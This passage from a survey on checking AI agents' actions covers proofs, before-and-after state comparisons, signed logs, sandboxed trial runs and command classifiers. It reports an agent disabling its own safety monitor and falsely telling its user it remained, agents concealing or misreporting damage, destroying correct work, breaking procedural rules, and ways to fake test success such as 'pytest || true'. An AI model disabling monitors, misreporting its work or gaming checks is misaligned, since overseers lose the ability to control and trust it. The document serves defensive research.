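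Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system detects only violations of written axioms. They think it suits a short list of firm prohibitions better than the many loosely defined rules of a business. Translating an agent's intentions into the fixed format also remains an open problem outside simple tasks like these.

### Do these methods improve on fixed permission rules?

The usual alternative is a fixed list of rules that determines which calls an agent may make. To be confident that the rules prevent harm, their author has to consider in advance every situation in which they would allow a call. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* compares this to driving, where it is easy to define a crash but much harder to list all the situations in which braking or accelerating would lead to one.

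In the travel contract, a rule that limits each night to 600 euros keeps the total within the 2,000-euro budget, because three nights then cost at most 1,800. But it would reject the 900-euro room at Aurora, even if the other two nights cost 500 each and the total was only 1,900. PC2 lets the agent divide the budget as it chooses, as long as it can prove that each booking keeps the total within 2,000.

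A better rule would allow a booking whenever the running total stays within 2,000 euros. For this clause, it accepts the same bookings as PC2 without proofs. The other two clauses require only looking up a rating and comparing a recipient with a list, so a short program could enforce the whole travel contract.

Proofs have an advantage when no simple program can decide whether a call is safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* shows that any safe rule based on the same tool models and view of the state allows only calls whose obligations are true. If the obligations are undecidable, every safe rule that a program can always apply must reject some calls whose obligations are true. An agent might still find proofs for some of these calls, but proofs are likely to be hardest to find in such cases, and nobody has measured how well agents find them.

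PC2 also requires somebody to write a model of each tool in advance that covers everything the tool might do, although different contracts can share the same models. The solver in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* similarly works out the consequences of each action from general axioms, so nobody needs a separate rule for a 250-yuan transfer that follows a 350-yuan one. The cryptographic certificates, by contrast, show only that an action satisfies whatever policy people chose. If that policy is a fixed permission rule, somebody still has to establish that the rule is safe.

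## What can be learned from the result, and what only from the trace?

The proofs in the previous section cover everything a tool might do, according to somebody's model of it. Once the agent has acted, or has tried the action in a sandbox, a checker can use evidence of what actually happened. There are roughly four levels of such evidence. For the agent that refunds a double charge, they might look like this:

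| Evidence | For the refund | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answer | A message that 40 euros are on their way | Whether a product such as a summary or a file is correct | What the agent did along the way |
| Final state | The shop's records afterwards | That the refund exists | Whether this agent made it, and what else changed |
| Difference between the states before and after | One new refund, and a balance 40 euros lower | That the records changed as intended and in no other way | What the agent read, sent elsewhere, or changed and then restored |
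| Full trace | Every lookup, message and tool call, in order | Whether the agent followed the rules for doing the task | Anything the recording software can't observe |

### What a correct output can hide

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that removes personal information from documents on the user's own computer. Someone then uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The copy did the same job but also loaded software that steals information. Nobody could have found the theft by examining the redacted documents. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI agents choose programs like this copy.

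In each task, the agent has to produce something ordinary, such as a redacted document or a transcript, and can choose from three programs with similar names. All three return the same output on the test inputs, but one of them, the counterfeit, also does something the task forbids. Depending on the task, it sends a network request, writes outside its output folder or reads an unrelated file. The agent gets no warning, but it can read the code of all three programs before choosing one. It works in a sandbox that logs which program ran and what that program did.

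Xu and colleagues ran 7,549 trials with 20 models. In one experiment of 180 trials, they randomised the counterfeit's position in the list. All 180 outputs were correct, but the agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 trials in which it came first, and in none of the 120 in which it came second or third. In a repeat of the experiment, agents ran it in 17, 1 and 0 of the 60 trials for the first, second and third positions. This is probably because agents often settle for the first program they open. All 27 failures in the first experiment came from the 79 trials in which the agent inspected only one program, and there were none when Xu and colleagues told agents to compare all three.

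Comparison helped less when the harmful code was harder to find. In a "layered" experiment, the code was in the program's main file, in a file it imports, or one step further away. Agents told only to think before choosing ran the counterfeit in 34 of 216 trials (15.7%), and agents told to compare all three programs ran it in 9 of 216 (4.2%). On two new kinds of task, comparison made almost no difference, with 26 failures in 60 trials without it and 25 with it. Seven models had never run the counterfeit when choosing among three programs. When it was the only program on offer, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials, so their earlier record depended on having a safe alternative.

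A better judge of outputs would not solve this problem, as Xu and colleagues prove. Take two runs with the same request q and the same input x, one clean and one compromised, that both return the correct output y. A judge who sees only q, x and y has exactly the same information in both cases. The probability p that the judge calls the run compromised is therefore also the same. The judge is right about the compromised run with probability p and about the clean run with probability 1 − p. If the two runs are equally likely, the overall chance of being right is

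> ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

This is no better than tossing a coin. If compromised runs are rare, a judge can be right more often by calling every run clean, but it would then miss every compromised run.

The same argument applies to the other levels of evidence. A checker can't establish a property if two episodes could differ in that property but give the checker identical evidence. Translation validation avoids the problem because its specification R(x, y) concerns only the source program and the compiled one, and the validator has both. A rule against sending a document to strangers concerns what happened during the run, which the output may not show.

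### Comparing the states before and after

If a task is supposed to change something, a checker can examine the result directly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks that compares the final database with a correct version prepared in advance. Because the whole database must match, the comparison catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated records, which a search for the requested record alone would miss.

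Outside benchmarks, a checker rarely has a correct final database to compare with. It can instead save a copy of the database before the agent starts and work out what changed. *Agent-Diff* (2026) does this by sorting the differences into new rows, deleted rows, and rows with the same identifier but different contents.

The next step is to decide whether these changes are acceptable. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), each task comes with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counts as unauthorised. This implements a frame condition, so the task's author doesn't have to predict all the ways an agent might cause damage. The comparison ignores columns such as timestamps, which differ on every run.

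Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, give this decision to a language model. They built six imitation websites, including an email service and a calendar, to produce training data for agents that operate a web browser. For a task that should change something, their software saves the website's database before and after the episode, and a tool called sqldiff lists the rows that differ. A language model then judges whether the list matches the change the task called for "and nothing else". Suppose the task is to move Tuesday's meeting with Dana to 3 pm, and the list looks like this:

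```
events, row 311   start time: Tue 14:00 -> Tue 15:00
events, row 318   deleted (Tue 15:00, dentist)
```

The first line is the change the user requested. The second shows that the agent deleted a dentist's appointment to make room, which the user might not learn from the agent's final message or from looking at the rescheduled meeting.

The judge can make mistakes, so it is part of the trusted base, but it assesses only a few changed rows. Awadallah and colleagues report that its verdicts are less noisy than those of the model judge they use on live websites, which scores whole episodes.

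For tasks that only ask for information, the agent's final answer is compared with one computed in advance. An agent that counted the unread emails correctly but also deleted one would pass. Requiring the database to stay the same would catch the deletion, though the rule might need exceptions for harmless changes, such as marking an email as read.

A comparison can also miss changes because it doesn't cover enough of the system. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when certain data change, and this trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. Rereading the invoice would confirm the update but miss the notification. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes A with the observed changes E and gives one of three results:

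- *Exact*: E is complete, and E = A.
- *Diverged*: E is complete, and E ≠ A.
- *Indeterminate*: the system can't establish that E is complete.

Without the last option, a checker that couldn't see the notifications would find that A and E match and accept the action. To establish completeness, EffectMatch must observe or block every route by which the operation could make a lasting change. In a test on twelve business tasks, it accepted all the clean runs and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of a task and a deliberately introduced fault. Observing or blocking every route would be harder in a system that the checker's owner doesn't control.

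The comparison software can also have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that worked out the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying a reference solution, then left the database in that state. An episode that had failed only because of its database changes would pass if scored again, because the database now contained the reference solution's changes. Scoring the same episode twice is a simple test for this bug.

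### What only the trace shows

Comparing two snapshots shows only the net change between them. If an agent deletes a customer's records and later restores them, the snapshots may be identical. Reading data leaves no difference either. In SINGED, comparing the disk before and after would reveal the counterfeit that writes outside its folder, but not the one that reads an unrelated file. The counterfeits that send a network request might not change the disk at all.

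The result also may not show whether an agent followed a rule about procedure. Suppose an agent must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. The shop's payment records may look the same whether the agent confirmed it before the refund, afterwards or never, but a trace shows the order of events.

Agents often break such rules even when they reach the right result. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agent achieved everything the task required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those. In 164 of these 254 runs the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it did or wrote something without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited (some runs had several faults). The share of successful runs in which the agent broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. Claude Opus 5 achieved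 the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Estimates of how common this problem is depend heavily on which rules are counted. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in more than three quarters of a Mistral model's. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score in 58 episodes, 48 of which contained at least one violation. But a common violation in that study was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the outcome. A checker that enforced every such rule would reject a lot of useful work.

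A trace isn't always more informative than a comparison of states. In the invoice example, a log of the agent's tool calls would contain an update and a success message but not the notification. SINGED likewise needed a log of what the programs did, because the agent's request to run a program looks much the same whatever the program does. A checker may therefore need both a trace and a comparison of states.

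Even a complete trace can't always show whether an agent has revealed a secret. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition of confidentiality, under which changing a secret should not noticeably change what the agent sends out. Applying this definition means comparing two possible runs, but a trace describes only one. Suppose an agent with access to an employee's medical results writes to the employer, "She will be away on Thursday." The trace could be the same whether the agent would send this message regardless of the results or only when a result is bad. In the first case the message reveals nothing about the results, but in the second an employer who knows the pattern can infer that a result is bad.

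With a compiled program, an analyst might compare the two runs by reasoning about the code. An agent's behaviour also depends on a language model, which nobody can analyse this way. Repeating the task with different medical results would give some evidence, but a finite number of runs can't prove confidentiality.

### Who keeps the record?

An agent's account of what it did is weak evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that removed a program's safety monitoring while changing the program to match another version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent later told its user, falsely, that the monitor was still in place. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Comparing the code before and after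 the change would have shown that the monitor was missing.

Agents may more often produce no report at all. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 9,468 trials with small open-weight models on nine database systems. In at least 20% of the trials where an agent caused damage, it left no usable account, mostly because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports that agents wrote missed or denied the damage. Larger models may report more reliably, but the GPT-6 Astra case shows that they can also make false reports.

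The obvious remedy is for something other than the agent to keep the record. This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations, since one agent usually can't inspect the other's systems. Ghosh (2026) proposes in *PCM* that messages between agents carry evidence for their claims. Suppose one agent asks another for a refund and claims that a person called Alice approved it. The first agent's digital signature shows that it sent the message, but not that Alice approved the refund, because an agent can sign a false claim.

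PCM therefore uses a separate service, called the signer, that the agent can't control. The signer records the agent's tool calls and people's approvals in a log that the agent can't write to. It marks whether the result of each call came from the agent or from a trusted program that ran the tool itself. The recipient checks the attached records and classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by the agent's report is never classified as proven.

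The log is *append-only*, meaning that the signer can add records but not change or remove old ones without detection. It relies on *hashes*, short fingerprints that are practically impossible to forge. For four records with hashes h1 to h4, the signer combines them with a hash function H:

> root = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

and signs the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the sender supplies the record, h4 and H(h1, h2). The recipient calculates h3 from the record, combines it with the other two values, and checks that the result equals the signed root. If anyone had altered record 3, the results would differ. The method works for large logs too, because a log of a million records needs only about 20 extra hashes per proof.

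PACE keeps an append-only record within a single system. Before each tool call, it saves the exact arguments and where they came from, and afterwards it adds the outcome. It also records blocked and cancelled calls. A verifier can use this record to recheck why the system allowed or blocked a call without rerunning the agent, which might act differently the second time. The recheck covers only the effects and information flows included in PACE's tool descriptions.

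### What a signed record leaves open

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real runs. PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies among them and proved 76 of the 78 honest claims. Ghosh also modelled six existing protocols, which accepted between 504 and all 712 of the lies. These figures depend on the mix of lies, which Ghosh chose, so they don't predict how often PCM would fail in practice.

All 10 accepted lies used genuine evidence that was out of date. In five of them, the sender cited software tests that had passed, but someone had since changed the code and the tests had failed. The sender chooses which records to attach, so it can show that something happened but can't show that nothing has happened since. Recipients can reduce this problem by refusing old evidence. Ghosh has also outlined a version in which the sender must include every record of its run since the event.

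A signature shows who recorded an event, but people can still misread what the event means. The command `pytest || true` runs a set of tests and reports success even if they fail. A signed record that this command succeeded would be authentic but wouldn't show that the tests passed. PCM rejects this trick, but some permitted commands can report success without running any tests, so the recipient has to know which tests it wants.

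An early draft of PCM had a similar weakness with approvals, because agents choose the names of their own calls. An agent could ask to read a file, name the request "refund-81-approved", and get Alice's approval. It could then truthfully claim that Alice had approved "refund-81-approved". PCM now requires the sender to include the record of what Alice was deciding, and it can also check that her approval covers the current request.

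A signed record can't show that the action was right, either. If Alice approves a refund to the wrong customer, the signer will accurately record her approval and the payment. To find the mistake, a checker has to compare the payment with a specification of who should receive it. The signer is also part of the trusted base, and if an attacker takes control of it, PCM's signatures no longer show that any recorded event took place.

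## Must the check come before the action takes effect?

The check has to come first if nobody can undo the action, as when an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger. For many other actions, it is better to run the action in an isolated environment, examine what it did, and then decide whether to keep the result. A check can therefore come at three moments:

- Before the action runs, when the checker has only the proposed action and the current state. The proofs attached to tool calls work at this moment.
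- After a trial run, when the checker can examine the actual effects and still discard them.
- After the effects are final, when a check can only find damage that someone then has to repair.

A compiler's validator works at the second moment. The compiler has already produced its program, but nobody has used it yet.

### Results are easier to judge than plans

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people judge the outcome, which they call "post-facto validation". They reasoned that people find it notoriously difficult to work out what code will do by reading it, and often much easier to look at the result.

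Checking an action after it takes effect is only reasonable if the user can undo the action or limit the damage. For example, the software can save a copy of an email before an agent deletes it, then put it back later if needed. Nobody can unsend an email once some time has passed, so a cautious user might let the agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues call limiting the damage in this way *damage confinement*. How much to confine depends on the user, who might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not let the agent deal with their bank.

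Undoing an unprotected agent's actions after it has finished often fails. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to recover from. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These figures probably overstate how often recovery fails, because people are more likely to report disasters than mistakes they fixed quickly. But they show that an undo feature has to be in place before the agent starts.

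### Snapshots, outboxes and compensating actions

Several systems from 2026 borrow the database idea of a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect either together or not at all. The simplest way to do this for files is to save a *snapshot*, a copy of their earlier state.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a case in which an agent edits one paragraph of a file and someone else then edits another. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A merging program removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were to the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undoing an action is also an action, so it too needs a frame condition, which specifies what must stay unchanged.

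*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the real files unchanged until the check is over. The agent works on a private version of the files, called *shadow state*, and its outgoing messages wait in an *effect outbox*. Cordon then checks the changes and messages together. If they pass, it applies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

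Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but the message could leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the message back to the logs even if the summary has changed the key's form.

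Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only after the damage, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were built around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so this result doesn't show how often it would miss other kinds of harm. Its undo feature is more clearly useful. In 15 trials it removed every trace of a failed step, typically in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could always continue. Restoring files with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, typically left 73 differences behind, because Git ignores files it hasn't been told to track.

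An outbox doesn't help when the agent needs a reply before it can continue. To plan a trip, it may need to know that the flight is booked before it books a hotel. Some actions then have to take effect partway through the task, and the only remedy is a *compensating action*, which offsets an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. Their system pairs "book flight" with "cancel flight" and takes the confirmation number from a log. It cancels the latest bookings first, so that nothing is cancelled while a later step still depends on it.

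A compensating action may not restore the original state exactly. For example, an airline can keep a fee when a booking is cancelled. There may also be no compensating action at all. If Perera and colleagues' system can't find one for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. They call this a simplifying assumption, but it fails for some of the most dangerous tools. A tool that sends email may have no compensating action because nobody can unsend an email.

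### Running a command before approving it

Shell commands, which agents use to run programs, are especially hard to judge in advance. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes

```
make clean && make
```

The program `make` follows instructions in a file called the Makefile. The instructions for "clean" delete only the build folder in one workspace, but delete the source code and the project's entire history in another. A checker that is given only the request and the command can't distinguish these cases.

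Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs the command to find out:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access and records which files the command touches, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't get the output yet.
3. It condenses the recording into an *effects report*, which covers lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. The report is typically under 1 kilobyte, compared with more than 60 for the full recording.
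4. A separate language model, the approver, receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It decides whether the effects are within the scope of the task.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the results and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database update with the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic check allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because it destroyed data without a backup. The agent then read the code, made a backup, and ran only the update.

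Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. To measure false rejects, they gave each task a harmless twin with the same request and command, in which only the tool's code is different. They compared Caper with six existing systems:

| System | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
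| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| CARE | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard blocked no harmless twins because it blocked nothing. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judging model, so the figure for auto mode doesn't measure the model that Anthropic uses. But the comparison with Caper is fair, because Caper's approver was also GPT-5.6 Luna. When they replaced auto mode's check with Caper inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

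Running the command helped mainly by preventing false rejects. When the approver instead received a prediction of the effects, based on the command and the files it referred to, 3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, slightly better than Caper's 7.8%. But the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it received the observed effects.

Caper keeps the results of the run it observed, so the check doesn't rely on a second run doing the same thing. But a program can plant a change that does harm later, or behave well because it detects the sandbox. An attacker could spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper in these ways. The approver can also misread a report.

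### Leaving the agent to undo its own mistakes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, the system with the second-lowest rate of harm. It holds an agent's file changes for the user to review at the end, and shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command so that the agent can correct its own mistakes. In the team's own tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks.

In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. A careful user could still have rejected the damaging changes at the end, so YoloFS might do better in practice than in the table. But only 22.5% of the dangerous tasks ended safely with the work done. Caper's rate was 60.8%, probably partly because it undoes only the offending command and gives the agent a reason.

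Wu and colleagues also used an existing set of 682 coding tasks, some of which involve leaking passwords or sending data out. Harm occurred in 21.2% of runs with YoloFS, close to the 19.7% with no approval at all, and in 6.7% of runs with Caper. Wu and colleagues explain YoloFS's poor result by pointing out that nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent. A summary of file changes arrives too late to prevent that. Caper avoids the problem by cutting off the network during the trial run, but commands that need the internet can then fail unless someone simulates the reply or allows certain sites.

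### Quick checks before anything runs

Caper typically takes about three seconds to reach a decision. A simpler check can run in milliseconds and stop many mistakes without a sandbox. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies checks of this kind, which test only whether an action is valid and unambiguous. It focuses mainly on *silent failures*, in which an action does the wrong thing without causing an error.

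Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone has added a line near the top since the agent read it. The editing tool then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, shifting a file by one line caused such edits to corrupt it 99.1% of the time. If the agent instead quotes the text to be replaced, the tool can reject the edit when it can't find that text, and the agent can reread the file.

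Refusing more often makes silent mistakes rarer. Althoubi's editing tool accepts an inexact match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But on files that had changed since the agent read them, it correctly applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a more permissive tool. The permissive tool made silent mistakes in 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts.

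For shell commands, Althoubi's checker tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program exists, and whether it accepts the options the agent has chosen. The checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10% of valid ones. All the false rejects came from the options test, because the help pages it relied on were incomplete or hard to parse. When the checker declined to judge the most ambiguous options, false rejects fell to 7% and it caught just as many errors. The first two tests alone caught half the errors with no false rejects, so Althoubi suggests letting those two block commands while the third only gives a warning.

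Althoubi argues that undoing actions can't replace these checks, because systems usually roll back only after an error, and a silent failure produces none. The travel-booking system does work this way, but Caper examines the effects of every command, whether or not an error occurs. Althoubi's checks also don't consider whether an action is a good idea, so they would allow a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

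### How often do command classifiers make mistakes?

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to decide whether a command may run, so that users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because these may contain prompt injections.

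The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
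| Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 artificial attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false rejects but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

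Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how they compare with human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see. In a controlled test, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less cautious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

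These results are consistent with the poor performance of text-based checks in Wu and colleagues' test. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, whereas Wu and colleagues hid the harm in the code that their commands ran.

### What a wrong rejection costs

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, which usually takes one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user, or stops the agent if no user is present.

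A wrong rejection can do more harm after the work is finished, because the agent may try to fix something that was already right. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond when their correct work is falsely blamed for a problem. The accusations came from messages, files and other parts of the agent's working environment rather than from a formal checker, but a wrong rejection puts an agent in much the same position.

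In one of the 365 tasks, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent can find the record that approved the certificate, but the deciding fact is on an outside provider's dashboard, which it can't open. The right response is to leave the certificate alone and ask for more information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

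The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In many of the stronger models' failures, as in the certificate case, the agent had found and cited the evidence for its work before damaging it. A better explanation of why the work was right would not have been enough to prevent these failures.

Mao and colleagues tested several remedies on two of the models. Without a remedy, the two models together damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. Telling the agent to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work reduced the rate to 13.2%. The rate fell to 10.8% with a program that looked for signs of a false confession and, when it found them, blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed. All the accusations in the study were false, so the results don't show how often these remedies would stop an agent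 from fixing a real mistake.

A checker can help by giving evidence with each rejection, as a compiler's validator does when it produces a counterexample. An agent told that its command shrinks the database by 12 kilobytes can investigate why, whereas it might respond to a bare "this is wrong" by changing things at random.

### Which actions suit which moment?

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes according to how easily someone can reverse them, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples and the last column below are not theirs, but follow from the evidence on timing:

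| Class | Example | Suggested policy | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a public web page | Act freely | Usually no need |
| Restorable | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Act, then notify the user | After a trial run, or soon after the edit |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel with a known cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Before booking, and again before the cancellation deadline |
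| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system | Ask each time | Before |
| Irreversible | Emailing a document to another company | Never act without approval | Before, using the finished email |

An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in an ordinary text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Even a private file edit stops being restorable once someone outside has read the new version. The classes are also hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI help. One of them then reviewed 148 of these ratings, again with AI help, and left only 75 unchanged, moving most of the others to a less reversible class. Their software therefore treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

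Some actions need checks at different times. A checker can test a refund's preconditions beforehand, but only a check days later can show whether the money arrived.

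## Does a second, independent derivation show that the first was right?

If two agents separately work out what a customer is owed and both arrive at 40 euros, the figure is more likely to be right than if only one agent had calculated it. How much more likely depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Experiments with programmers and with language models have found that shared mistakes are far more common than they would be if errors were independent.

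*Re-derivation* means producing an answer or action a second time by another route and comparing the two. Unlike a compiler's validator, which compares the output with the source program, re-derivation compares one output with another, so nobody has to write down what a correct output is. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that uses this method to prepare reference answers from professional documents. One worker writes an analysis. Another receives the question, the evidence and a description of each required result without its value, and derives the results again. A third compares the two analyses item by item. Because "agreement is not proof", it also reopens the evidence to check premises that both analyses might share.

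With actions, the second agent should only propose what it would do. If both agents carried out the 40-euro refund, the customer would get 80 euros.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two derivations are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases (1% × 1%). If half of each one's errors are shared, both are wrong in about 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often.

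Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If both derivations have the error rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

> P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two derivations always fail together. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives:

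| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of one derivation's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | about half |
| 1 | 1% | none |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of the two derivations makes joint errors 11 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Two matching results may both be right or share the same error, and comparing them can't show which, so the correlation has to be estimated from other evidence, such as tests with known answers.

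How strongly agreement supports an answer also depends on the kind of answer. Two unrelated mistakes in calculating an amount of money will rarely produce the same wrong figure, so comparing the results will usually reveal that something is wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so comparing them can't reveal the mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked 15 language models to judge pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the test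 could prove an error in only 2% to 11%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have used re-derivation in software for decades, under the name *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. With only two versions, a disagreement can trigger a safe fallback. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red.

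Reliability predictions for such systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

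Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates implied only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and some faults appeared in programs from both universities.

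One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can measure the angle at one of the points, and the three are in line if this angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, since it was clear and they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. Some advocates of N-version programming disputed their work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

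### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Write θ(x) for the proportion of programmers whose programs fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

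> average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

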